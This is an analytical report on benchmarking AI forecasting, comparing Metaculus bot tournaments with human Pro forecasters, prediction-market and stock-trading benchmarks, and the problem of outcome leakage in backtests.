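Suppose forecaster A gives an event an 80% chance and forecaster B gives it 70%. If the event happens, A scores 100 × ln(0.80/0.70), or about +13. If it doesn't, A scores 100 × ln(0.20/0.30), or about −41, because A gave the actual outcome only 20% and B gave it 30%. On average, A gains 2.6 points if the true chance is 80% and loses 2.8 if it is 70%. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest probabilities.

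A team with an average score of −20 against the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 29% when the Pros gave 35%. A team that averages −1.25 typically gave it about 1% less.

Unlike the Brier score, a logarithmic score puts no limit on the loss from one confident mistake. In early 2025, one question asked whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly contest. Metaculus reports that the Pros put the chance at 0.7% and the bots put it at 81%. A bot did finish in the top 100. The formula gives the bots about 475 points for this question, enough to move the average over 100 questions by nearly five. The bots gained these points without reasoning better than the Pros, who knew that the bots then stood 277th and 299th. The bots had failed to find their own rank.

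The peer score compares a forecaster's predictions with the geometric mean of everyone else's, so a forecaster of average accuracy scores zero. Two peer scores are therefore comparable only if the forecasters were scored against mostly the same opponents.

### The Spring 2026 table

Metaculus's in-house bots mostly use the same method. The bot collects news, usually through a service called AskNews, puts it into a prompt of about 30 lines, asks the model for a forecast five times and combines the answers. The prompt tells the model to consider the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. It also tells the model to lean towards the status quo. Since every model gets the same basic forecasting advice, most of the difference between two bots should come from the model.

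The table lists the twelve best bots and one other, with their average peer scores against the other in-house bots. The last column comes from a separate Metaculus leaderboard, which the next subsection explains. "High" means high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers.

| Spring rank | Model | Spring 2026 score (95% interval) | Running leaderboard, June 2026 |
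|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high | 11.3 (7.2 to 15.5) | 16.1 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 8.9 (6.4 to 11.5) | 14.9 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, high | 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1) | 13.4 |
| 4 | o3 | 8.5 (5.2 to 11.7) | 13.6 |
| 5 | DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 7.2 (3.8 to 10.6) | 10.1 |
| 6 | Grok 4.1 Fast, high | 6.9 (2.8 to 11.0) | not listed |
| 7 | GPT-4.1, special prompt | 6.8 (3.1 to 10.6) | not listed |
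| 8 | o4-mini, high | 6.6 (2.5 to 10.7) | not listed |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 6.5 (3.7 to 9.3) | not listed |
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 (2.9 to 9.5) | 12.0 |
| 11 | Grok 4 | 6.2 (2.5 to 9.8) | 9.9 |
| 12 | DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 5.9 (1.8 to 10.0) | 10.2 |
| below 12 | GPT-5.1 | 4.6 (1.3 to 7.8) | 13.7 |

Metaculus declines to call GPT-5.1 the best model because its lead over the next three is small. The top twelve scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, while the typical standard error of a single score is 1.8, so chance alone could produce a spread like this among twelve equally good bots. Selecting the top twelve from a list of 65 narrows the spread, so the full list must be more informative than its first twelve places. Release date doesn't predict rank well near the top of the table either. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, eight months before GPT-5.2, and the two finished level.

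Metaculus doesn't publish exam scores for its bots, and comparing these twelve on GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam would tell us little anyway. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and noise in the forecasting scores alone would probably keep it below that. The exam scores would also have to come from the same reasoning setting as the forecasts, since the two versions of GPT-5.1 are so far apart. Comparable scores may also become scarcer. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations.

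The correlation of 0.80 between FutureEval and the ECI doesn't fill the gap, because the ECI is not a knowledge test.

### A second ranking of the same models

Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard, for which it runs each major model with the fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions. It updates the scores as the questions resolve. The scores come from head-to-head comparisons between models, with GPT-4o's score set to zero. Metaculus counts only the forecasts from a model's first year, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages.

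In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with high reasoning effort (19.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (18.0) led this list. Neither is in the Spring top twelve, although Metaculus ran Claude Opus 4.5 that season. A static benchmark that ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first would therefore appear to predict forecasting skill well when judged against this list, but poorly against the Spring one.

Eight of the Spring top twelve also appear on the running leaderboard, and the two lists rank them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86. (Metaculus doesn't publish this figure; it is calculated from the scores in the table.) Adding standard GPT-5.1, which came last of the nine in Spring but third on the running list, cuts the correlation to 0.55. The 95% intervals run from roughly 0.3 to 0.98 for the eight models and from −0.2 to 0.9 for the nine. A single model can therefore change the result from nearly the same order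 to perhaps no relationship, even though both tests use the same platform, the same prompt and probably some of the same questions. There is no reason to expect a static benchmark to match either list more closely than the lists match each other.

### Reasoning effort

In Spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries (p = 0.004). However, the pairs answered the same questions, so they are not independent trials.

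The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, at 6.8 points, which is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in the table. Both versions are the same model and presumably store the same facts, so forecasting skill can change a good deal while knowledge stays fixed, at least by this measure. Forecasting skill may still track exam performance, because extra reasoning usually raises scores on hard science questions as well.

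Earlier evidence was less consistent. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that more reasoning helped o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but o3 did worse at its high setting. On the running leaderboard, o3 scores slightly higher at high effort (14.5 against 13.6), and GPT-5 does equally well at both settings.

### Search

Eleven of the Spring bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched in different ways. The bot that used Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the best average, 3.5 points (−2.0 to 9.0), just ahead of the AskNews bot at 3.2 (−0.3 to 6.8). The AskNews bot's interval overlapped with most of the others, including that of a bot that did no research.

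News may still help a forecaster, because the intervals are seven to eleven points wide and could include a gain as large as the one GPT-5.1 got from extra reasoning. In a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) also cites a live test of AIA Forecaster, whose Brier score became 3.6 times as large without search. The tournaments do suggest that the choice of search provider matters little. A Metaculus analysis of the first quarter of 2025 found an advantage for AskNews, but a later study over three seasons found that the winning provider kept changing.

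### Scaffolds

A scaffold is the program around a model. It plans searches, repeats and combines forecasts, and adjusts the result. For the first year, scaffolds seemed to matter less than the model. Plain in-house bots finished fourth, sixth, first and second in the first four seasons, against bots that developers had spent weeks building. The best plain bot then fell to 14th of 134 in Fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026.

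Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress. In Fall 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain baseline using the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 peer points per question. The best plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals six to twelve months of progress. The estimate is probably too high, because bots that finish at the top of a large field have usually had some luck. The 0.9-point rate also draws partly on the running leaderboard, whose scale only roughly matches tournament scores.

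Scaffolds had also worked before Fall 2025. In Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, a hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot came eighth using only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while Metaculus' plain GPT-4o bot came second to last. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which covers the Fall 2025 season, explains the shift by saying that once everybody uses a frontier model, the remaining differences come from the scaffold. By then, 34 of the 39 developers who replied used a frontier model.

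The Spring comparison between plain and scaffolded bots is harder to interpret because Metaculus froze its own bots for the season but let developers switch to newer models. Of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the survey, nine used GPT-5.4, and none of the leading in-house bots did. Some of the scaffolded bots' advantage that season therefore came from the models they used.

Nobody has shown which parts of a scaffold do the work. Metaculus compared 33 features of the Spring bots with their scores, using up to 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. Four features passed the usual 5% threshold, where luck alone would produce one or two, and after correction for the number of tests none was significant. Several of the strongest results from the Fall survey faded in Spring:

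| Feature | Correlation with score, Fall 2025 | Correlation with score, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

In Spring, using GPT-5.4 had the largest correlation with score, 0.42 (p = 0.007 before correction, 0.24 after). Among bots that used a flagship model, the main model's release date correlated with score at only 0.14. Newer flagships generally do better on static benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that benchmark gains stop separating stronger bots from weaker ones once they all use recent, strong models. Like the rest of the survey, this result may be noise, since 35 bots is a small sample. Developers who pick the newest model may also differ in other ways.

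Contests against ordinary Metaculus users also separate plain models from full systems. In the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, the plain in-house bots that Metaculus singles out finished 37th of 551, 23rd of 539 and 33rd of 1,130 in three successive contests. Those places flatter them, since most entrants answer few questions. Among people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the same bots were in the middle or the lower half. Scaffolded bots have done far better: de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup, including first. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such bots.)

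### The bot team against the Pros

Metaculus has compared the bot team with the Pro team in six seasons. Negative scores mean that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
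| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for that season and a sample of about 100 questions.

The Pros have won every season, but their last two wins could easily be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, warns against reading the Spring result as a tie, since 99 questions are too few to establish that the true difference is zero. Still, the change in the gap from Q2 2025 to Spring 2026 is about four standard errors, far too large to be explained by luck in the draw of questions. The interval also narrowed by more than half with almost the same number of questions, so the bots' forecasts had moved much closer to the Pros' on the typical question.

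The Pros did better on 64% of the Spring questions, but the average was nearly level because the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots look worse when forecasters are compared individually than when they are compared as teams. In Q2 2025 every Pro outscored every bot. Nine of the ten Pros still did so in Spring, and four did in Summer.

Combining bots helps up to a point. In Spring the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In Summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, because weak bots move the median away from the good forecasts.

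Results by question type rest on few questions each, but the bots improved on all three types:

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.5 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.0 (9) |
| Numerical | −23.2 (21) | +3.5 (21) |

The numerical result is somewhat hard to interpret, because a bot can gain points on numerical questions by exploiting the scoring. If a question asks how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, the answer must be a whole number, and a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers. A person drawing a smooth curve on the website can't easily do that. Metaculus treats this as an unfair advantage and converts such questions to a format that removes it. Its system also rejects the very worst numerical forecasts, from bots and people alike, so those forecasts never lower a bot's score.

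### Why the gap stayed open for a year

Scores on most kinds of static benchmarks rose with each OpenAI release from o1-preview to o1 to o3, between Q3 2024 and Q2 2025. Over the same period, the bots' score against the Pros, if anything, got worse. A projection of the gap based on 2024 exam results would have been badly wrong for a year and wrong again in 2026.

Noise explains part of why the gap did not shrink steadily. Metaculus titled its Q4 2024 analysis *Bots Are Closing The Gap* after the bots' score moved from −11.3 to −8.9, and the author later agreed in the comments that the title was "a bit dramatic". A constant gap of about 15 points fits all four seasons comfortably (p ≈ 0.3), as Metaculus itself suggested. Noise is less convincing as the whole explanation. A steady gain of 0.9 points a month would have shrunk the gap by about eight points over those nine months, which fits the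 four scores poorly (p ≈ 0.03).

The questions also changed. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and in 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in Q2 2025, compared with an average of about −10 in 2024, so the new question types account for roughly half of the apparent decline. The remaining difference is small enough to be chance.

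Metaculus also thinks that the Pros improved. The Pros said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's forecasting habits had helped them more than AI tools had. A head-to-head score measures the gap with a human team, so it can stay the same even when both sides improve.

The in-house GPT-4o bot's falling rank is evidence that the other bots improved. It stayed in the contest all year with only minor changes, and finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. But its own forecasts probably got slightly worse as its training data aged, which may explain some of the fall. The in-house Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot was more erratic, finishing 13th of 55, then 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96.

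Model quality affects tournament results, but developers don't always run the model with the best exam scores. Most passed over o1 in Q1 2025 and o3 in Q2 because of the cost, and Metaculus's plain bots with those models finished first and second. The bot team therefore lagged behind the best available models for most of the year. By the time it caught up in late 2025, developers were also getting more out of their scaffolds.

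By a rough estimate, these changes are large enough to explain the jump. Nine months of model progress at 0.9 points a month adds about 8 points, and a good scaffold added 5 to 11 more. The total is 13 to 19 points, and the bot team's score rose by 18.8. The agreement is partly luck, because the scaffold estimate is probably too high and the peer scores behind both estimates come from a different field of opponents. Still, it is consistent with the view that model progress alone would have closed less than half of the gap.

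Plain models, the kind that static benchmarks grade, are still well behind the Pros. On the running leaderboard in June 2026, the Pros scored 36.0, the combined forecast of Metaculus's users 22.4 and the best model 19.5. Metaculus's straight-line projection had plain models passing the Pros only around June 2027. The ten-bot team had nearly matched the Pros months before the June 2026 leaderboard.

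## Live prediction markets and stock trading

ForecastBench and Metaculus score the probabilities that models give. Other benchmarks compare models with prediction market prices, or give each model a simulated portfolio and measure its final value. Two trading benchmarks, LiveTradeBench and StockBench, conclude that high scores on static benchmarks don't carry over to markets. Their evidence is weak, mainly because a few months of trading results are mostly noise.

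On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a forecast of about 40%. Prophet Arena, KalshiBench and ForecastGym score the probabilities models give on questions from such markets, while LiveTradeBench and StockBench score the models' trades.

| Benchmark | Models | Material | Period | Main score | Static measure compared with results |
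|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | 23 versions | 1,367 events | up to 11 October 2025 | Brier score | none |
| KalshiBench | 5 | 300 questions | 46 days, October–November 2025 | Brier score, calibration | none |
| ForecastGym | 4, plus 1 later model | 144 questions | 14 days from 14 September 2026 | Brier score | none |
| LiveTradeBench | 21 | 15 stocks, 10 prediction markets | 50 trading days, August–October 2025 | return | LMArena ratings |
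| StockBench | 13 | 20 stocks | 82 trading days, March–June 2025 | return and risk | none |

### Probabilities scored against the market

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which tests models on 20 new events a day from the exchange Kalshi. Every model gets the current prices and the same news, gathered by a single search program. The researchers discard forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolves, when access to breaking news matters more than judgement. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort came first with a Brier score of 0.184, against 0.187 for the market price. Both figures have a margin of error of about 0.006, so GPT-5 and the market were level. Models that saw only the prices did almost as well as models that saw prices and news, so some of the models' accuracy probably comes from the market, as on ForecastBench's tournament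 leaderboard.

Yang and colleagues don't compare these results with any static benchmark. The nearest thing is a memory test on 100 Kalshi events from before each model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5 was right about every economics and politics event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout claimed to remember events of every kind, but almost all its memories of weather and politics were false, and it ranked 19th of the 23 models at forecasting. This fits the idea that better knowledge helps forecasting, but it compares only two models, and Yang and colleagues leave open how much false memories harm a forecast.

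KalshiBench is a backtest, since all its questions had resolved before the models answered them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models the questions without news or prices. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 from always answering 40%, the share of events that happened. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, far worse than answering 50% every time. Because the models gave the right yes-or-no answer at similar rates, 64% to 69%, Nel concluded that calibration is distinct from accuracy. Nel also concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

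Nel's tables suggest a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 of the 300 questions, yet 299 of its confidence figures were 50% or higher. It almost certainly gave its confidence in its own answer, which Nel then scored as the probability of yes. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same mismatch, with 96 yes answers and 257 figures of 50% or higher, and Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 show it less severely. Claude Opus 4.5 shows little mismatch, with 109 yes answers and 123 figures of 50% or higher. It is the only model that seems to have followed the format, and also the only one that beat the base rate. If GPT-5.2's figures are read as confidence in its own answers, they average 80%, while 65% of the answers were right. It was therefore still overconfident, but by 15 points instead of the 40 that Nel reports.

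*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) controls best for what the models could see. Every two days, the researchers recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. After the events, they replayed those results to the models, leaving out any item that showed the question's market price. The four main models all came out before the first question opened. On the last forecast for each question, these models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, released just after the questions closed, scored 0.208.

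Without the search results, every model scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so the background knowledge that an exam like MMLU measures was not enough on these questions. Much of what the models lacked was information that nobody could have learned in training. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. When Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnose the forecasts that trailed the market badly, it attributed them to missing public information nearly three times as often as to misreading.

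The choice of search service also affected scores more than the choice of model. Switching services moved Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models were 0.027 apart. The four models' ranking with one service was unrelated to their ranking with another. That could be chance with so few models, but it means a correlation between a static benchmark and a live test may depend on the search service.

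FutureX, a fifth live test of forecasting, grades answers without using probabilities, so it can't detect poor calibration. It releases questions every week, and released 80 in one week of September 2026. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), which enters its own agent in the test, reports that the questions fall into four levels weighted 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The two heaviest levels are open-ended, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) leaves them out of its main comparison because they don't suit probability forecasts. On 80 questions, an agent that gets half of them right has a standard error of more than five percentage points, and the unequal weights make it larger.

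### How a worse forecaster can earn more

Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and a Yes contract costs *m*. A trader who spends $1 on Yes contracts can expect a profit of

q/m − 1

and a trader who spends it on No contracts can expect (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1. The trader's own forecast *f* appears in neither formula. It decides only which side to buy and whether to bet at all. The Brier score, by contrast, penalises the whole distance between *f* and *q*.

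In the trading simulation by Tao and colleagues, a forecaster stakes $1 whenever its forecast differs from the price by more than five percentage points. Suppose a contract is priced at 50 cents and the event has a true chance of 60%. A cautious forecaster that estimates 54% would not bet, while a bold one that estimates 72% would stake $1.

| | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected profit |
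|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 50% | 0.250 | none | none |
| Cautious forecaster | 54% | 0.244 | none | 0 |
| Bold forecaster | 72% | 0.254 | $1 on Yes | 20 cents |

The cautious forecaster is more accurate but earns nothing, because its forecast is too close to the market price to trigger a bet. The bold forecaster is less accurate than the market price but makes money, because the price is too low and it buys the right side. Its expected profit is about 14 cents after Kalshi's fee and a one-cent cost for crossing the gap between buying and selling prices.

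Yang and colleagues give a second case, again with a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%. One forecaster estimates 45% and another 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.263 against 0.330, but loses an average of 10 cents per contract because its estimate is on the wrong side of the price. The second gains an average of 10 cents per contract.

Much depends on how the trader sizes the bets. A trader can instead split each dollar between Yes and No in proportion to its own probabilities, which Yang and colleagues show is the best policy for someone who values money on a logarithmic scale. The expected growth of the trader's money is then

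q × ln(f/m) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − m))

This is Metaculus's head-to-head score against the market, divided by 100. Under this rule, the cautious forecaster's money grows by about 1.3% per bet and the bold one's shrinks by about 1.3%. Profit therefore rewards accuracy when stakes follow stated probabilities, but with flat $1 stakes it rewards betting on the side the market has underpriced.

Prophet Arena stakes the same amount on every bet, and its rankings of models by accuracy and by return hardly agree. Their rank correlation is only about 0.15 (calculated from the published results). Of the 23 model versions, GPT-4o came 15th on the Brier score and 2nd on return, while Grok 4 came 5th on the Brier score and 20th on return. No model broke even. The best got back 98 cents per dollar bet, and a bettor who adopted the market's own probabilities got back 90 cents. Most of the returns have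 margins of error of four to twelve cents, so the ranking by return is largely due to chance.

All four models also lost money on ForecastGym under the five-point rule. When they sold at the next collection date, they lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar because prices tended to move away from their forecasts. These losses were statistically significant for three of the four. When they held each contract until it settled, Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate model, lost the least (3.7 cents), and GPT-5.6 Terra, the most accurate, lost the most (5.7 cents). With only 144 questions, the intervals extend more than 20 cents either way, too wide for this profit ranking to be meaningful.

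### What the trading tests say about static scores

In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), each model receives prices and news headlines every day and sets the share of its imaginary money to keep in each asset. Trades cost nothing. All 21 models gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on stocks, but 17 lost money on Polymarket, and the worst lost 58%.

Yu and colleagues compared these results with ratings from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. The rank correlation between rating and return was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They concluded that strong general benchmark scores don't necessarily bring better trading. Their introduction mentions knowledge quizzes, but LMArena ratings are based on people's votes, so the experiment doesn't test a knowledge benchmark. It is also somewhat unclear what the correlations describe, because the text gives them for returns but the accompanying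 chart plots the Sharpe ratio, which is return divided by its volatility.

With 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.5 for stocks and from about −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket. The stock result is consistent with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction. The Polymarket result (p ≈ 0.09) weakly suggests that higher-rated models do worse, but this could be chance.

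In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) backtested 13 models trading the stocks of 20 large American companies, starting each model with a simulated $100,000. They write that success at static financial question answering, such as calculating figures from company reports, doesn't necessarily translate into effective trading. They report neither question-answering scores for the 13 models nor a correlation, so their claim assumes that these models would do well on such tests.

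The trading half of the claim is doubtful too. According to the abstract, most models struggle to beat buying equal amounts of every stock and holding them. But 8 of the 13 models earned more than the 0.4% return from that strategy, and 11 ranked above it when Chen and colleagues combined return with two measures of risk.

### Skill, luck and appetite for risk

Models' trading scores over these periods look like mostly noise, which a static benchmark can't predict. Seven models took part in both StockBench and LiveTradeBench. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the highest stock return of the seven in StockBench and the lowest in LiveTradeBench, while GPT-5 came last in StockBench and second in LiveTradeBench. The two rankings correlate at about −0.5. Seven models are too few to show a real reversal, and the two benchmarks used different stocks and dates, but there is no sign of a stable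 trading skill that a static benchmark could predict. Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the same models' risk-adjusted results on stocks and on Polymarket.

Models that forecast live events more accurately don't clearly earn higher trading returns. Fourteen models appear in both Prophet Arena and LiveTradeBench, which overlapped in time. The more accurate forecasters on Prophet Arena did slightly worse on Polymarket trades (a rank correlation of about −0.2) and somewhat better on stocks (about 0.4), but neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Since even live forecasting accuracy doesn't clearly predict trading returns, a weak correlation between those returns and LMArena scores is little evidence against static benchmarks. Accuracy scores are more consistent across benchmarks. Prophet Arena and FutureEval, which both grade probabilities, rank models similarly.

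Repeated runs of the same model show that luck has a large effect on trading results. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In LiveTradeBench, the best and worst models were 4.5 points apart on stocks. Wang's backtests included a bear market and a crash, which would widen the gaps between runs, but the comparison still casts doubt on rankings based on a single run per model. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and GPT-OSS-120B had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, while the averages of all 13 models spanned only 5.3 points.

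The tests are also far too short to separate skill from luck. The t-statistic of an investment record is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of its length in years. A trader who beats the market with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Reaching it over LiveTradeBench's 50 trading days would take a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5.

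Trading results also depend on whether the market rises or falls during the test. Chen and colleagues reran their models on a falling market (January to April 2025) and a rising one (May to August), and GPT-OSS-120B went from the bottom of the ranking to the top. All the models trailed the buy-and-hold portfolio in the falling market and beat it in the rising one. Wang split each return into the part explained by the market and common investment styles, and the remainder, called alpha. Across 91 runs of six models, the market and investment styles accounted for a median 78% of the return, and no run had significant alpha. The models' decisions did no better than picking random stocks from the same sector.

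Knowledge tests also don't measure appetite for risk. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-5 nearly always kept less than 10% of its money in cash, while Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20%. On Polymarket, models with more volatile portfolios tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about −0.65 between volatility and return. Returns were much more closely related to volatility than to LMArena ratings. Bad bets also increase volatility, so the correlation doesn't prove that caution would have reduced losses. But higher-rated models may have done worse on Polymarket because they traded more aggressively, not because they judged the events less well.

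The scaffold also matters, as it does in Metaculus's tournaments. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) cites a live test, Agent Market Arena, in which the agent's design explained more of the variation in results than the choice of language model did.

Better models might still do better at the research behind a trading strategy. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine frontier models each develop a strategy on Chinese share data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the frozen strategies on 2024 data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts.

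Companies that sell forecasting or trading systems have an incentive to publish their good months, and some will have good months by luck. A company's reported profit is therefore an unproven claim until the company publishes the full list of bets, with their sizes and dates, including the runs that lost money. Independent evidence of profit is scarce. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), another survey, calls the evidence for forecasting agents mixed. For trading, it cites PolyBench, a prediction-market benchmark that recorded losses in simulated trades.

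## Backtests: telling memory from forecasting

Researchers often use backtests because they can score a model the same day, instead of waiting for live questions to resolve, and repeat the test for every new model. They ask the model about events that have already happened, such as an election in 2024, and try to keep the outcome from it. But if the outcome leaks through the model's training data or search results, the model can answer without forecasting, and the test then measures knowledge of recent history, much as an exam would.

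A small amount of leakage can change backtest scores substantially. Suppose two models both have a Brier score of 0.20 on questions whose outcomes they haven't learned, but one has learned the outcomes of 15% of the questions in the backtest and answers those perfectly. Its overall score is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. That lead of 0.03 is bigger than the gap between the best and worst of the four main models on ForecastGym. Leakage can also make static benchmarks look like better predictors of forecasting skill than they are, because a model that stores more facts will do better on both a knowledge benchmark and a leaky backtest.

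### How outcomes reach the model

Asking only about events after a model's knowledge cutoff is an obvious safeguard, but developers publish that date to warn users when answers become unreliable, and they don't promise that the model has seen nothing later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. This isn't proof that it had seen later data, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model may have guessed. The model's release date is a safer limit, because most developers don't change a model after releasing it, but using it leaves fewer usable questions.

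Search is a bigger problem. Most backtests let the model search the web and rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They used them to search for pages from before each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer. On Google, 41% of the questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and 71% had at least one with a major clue. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 55% and 81%.

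Date filters let later information through mainly because pages change after their publication date. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that nobody had edited, but the page included a box of related stories, one of which was about a launch in December 2023. Other pages carry wrong dates. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

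El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much leaks improve a model's score. They gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all after its cutoff, and varied the pages it could read. It scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with clean pages, both barely better than always answering 50%. With pages that contained the answer or a major clue, its score improved to 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the improvement would be smaller on a typical set. The same model also rated the pages for leaks, so it may have misread some pages the same way when rating and when forecasting.

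The order of search results can reveal later information even when every page has the right date and no later edits. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The search engine ranks old pages using what people have since found important.

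Hindsight can also enter a backtest through the choice of questions. In 2021 somebody might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died. A model that knows it is taking a backtest can therefore infer that the answer is no without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 test set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a benchmark unrelated to Prophet Arena, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

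Questions based on news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Dai, Teehan and Ren, generates its questions from daily news. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by their own judgement, that more than 90% of the questions are this specific. They also found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them.

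### Telling a model to forget

A simpler fix is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 resolved Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the outcomes in training. The rest had resolved after all the cutoffs. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, they would do equally well on both groups when given it.

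Without the instruction, the models had Brier scores of about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving about 0.07 (calculated from the published gaps and averaged over the nine models), which is more than the usual difference between two strong models. The newer questions weren't much harder in themselves, since early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one.

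Memory also changed which model looked better. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a later training cutoff than GPT-5.1, and questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall between the two cutoffs. On those questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23. A backtest on late 2024 would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

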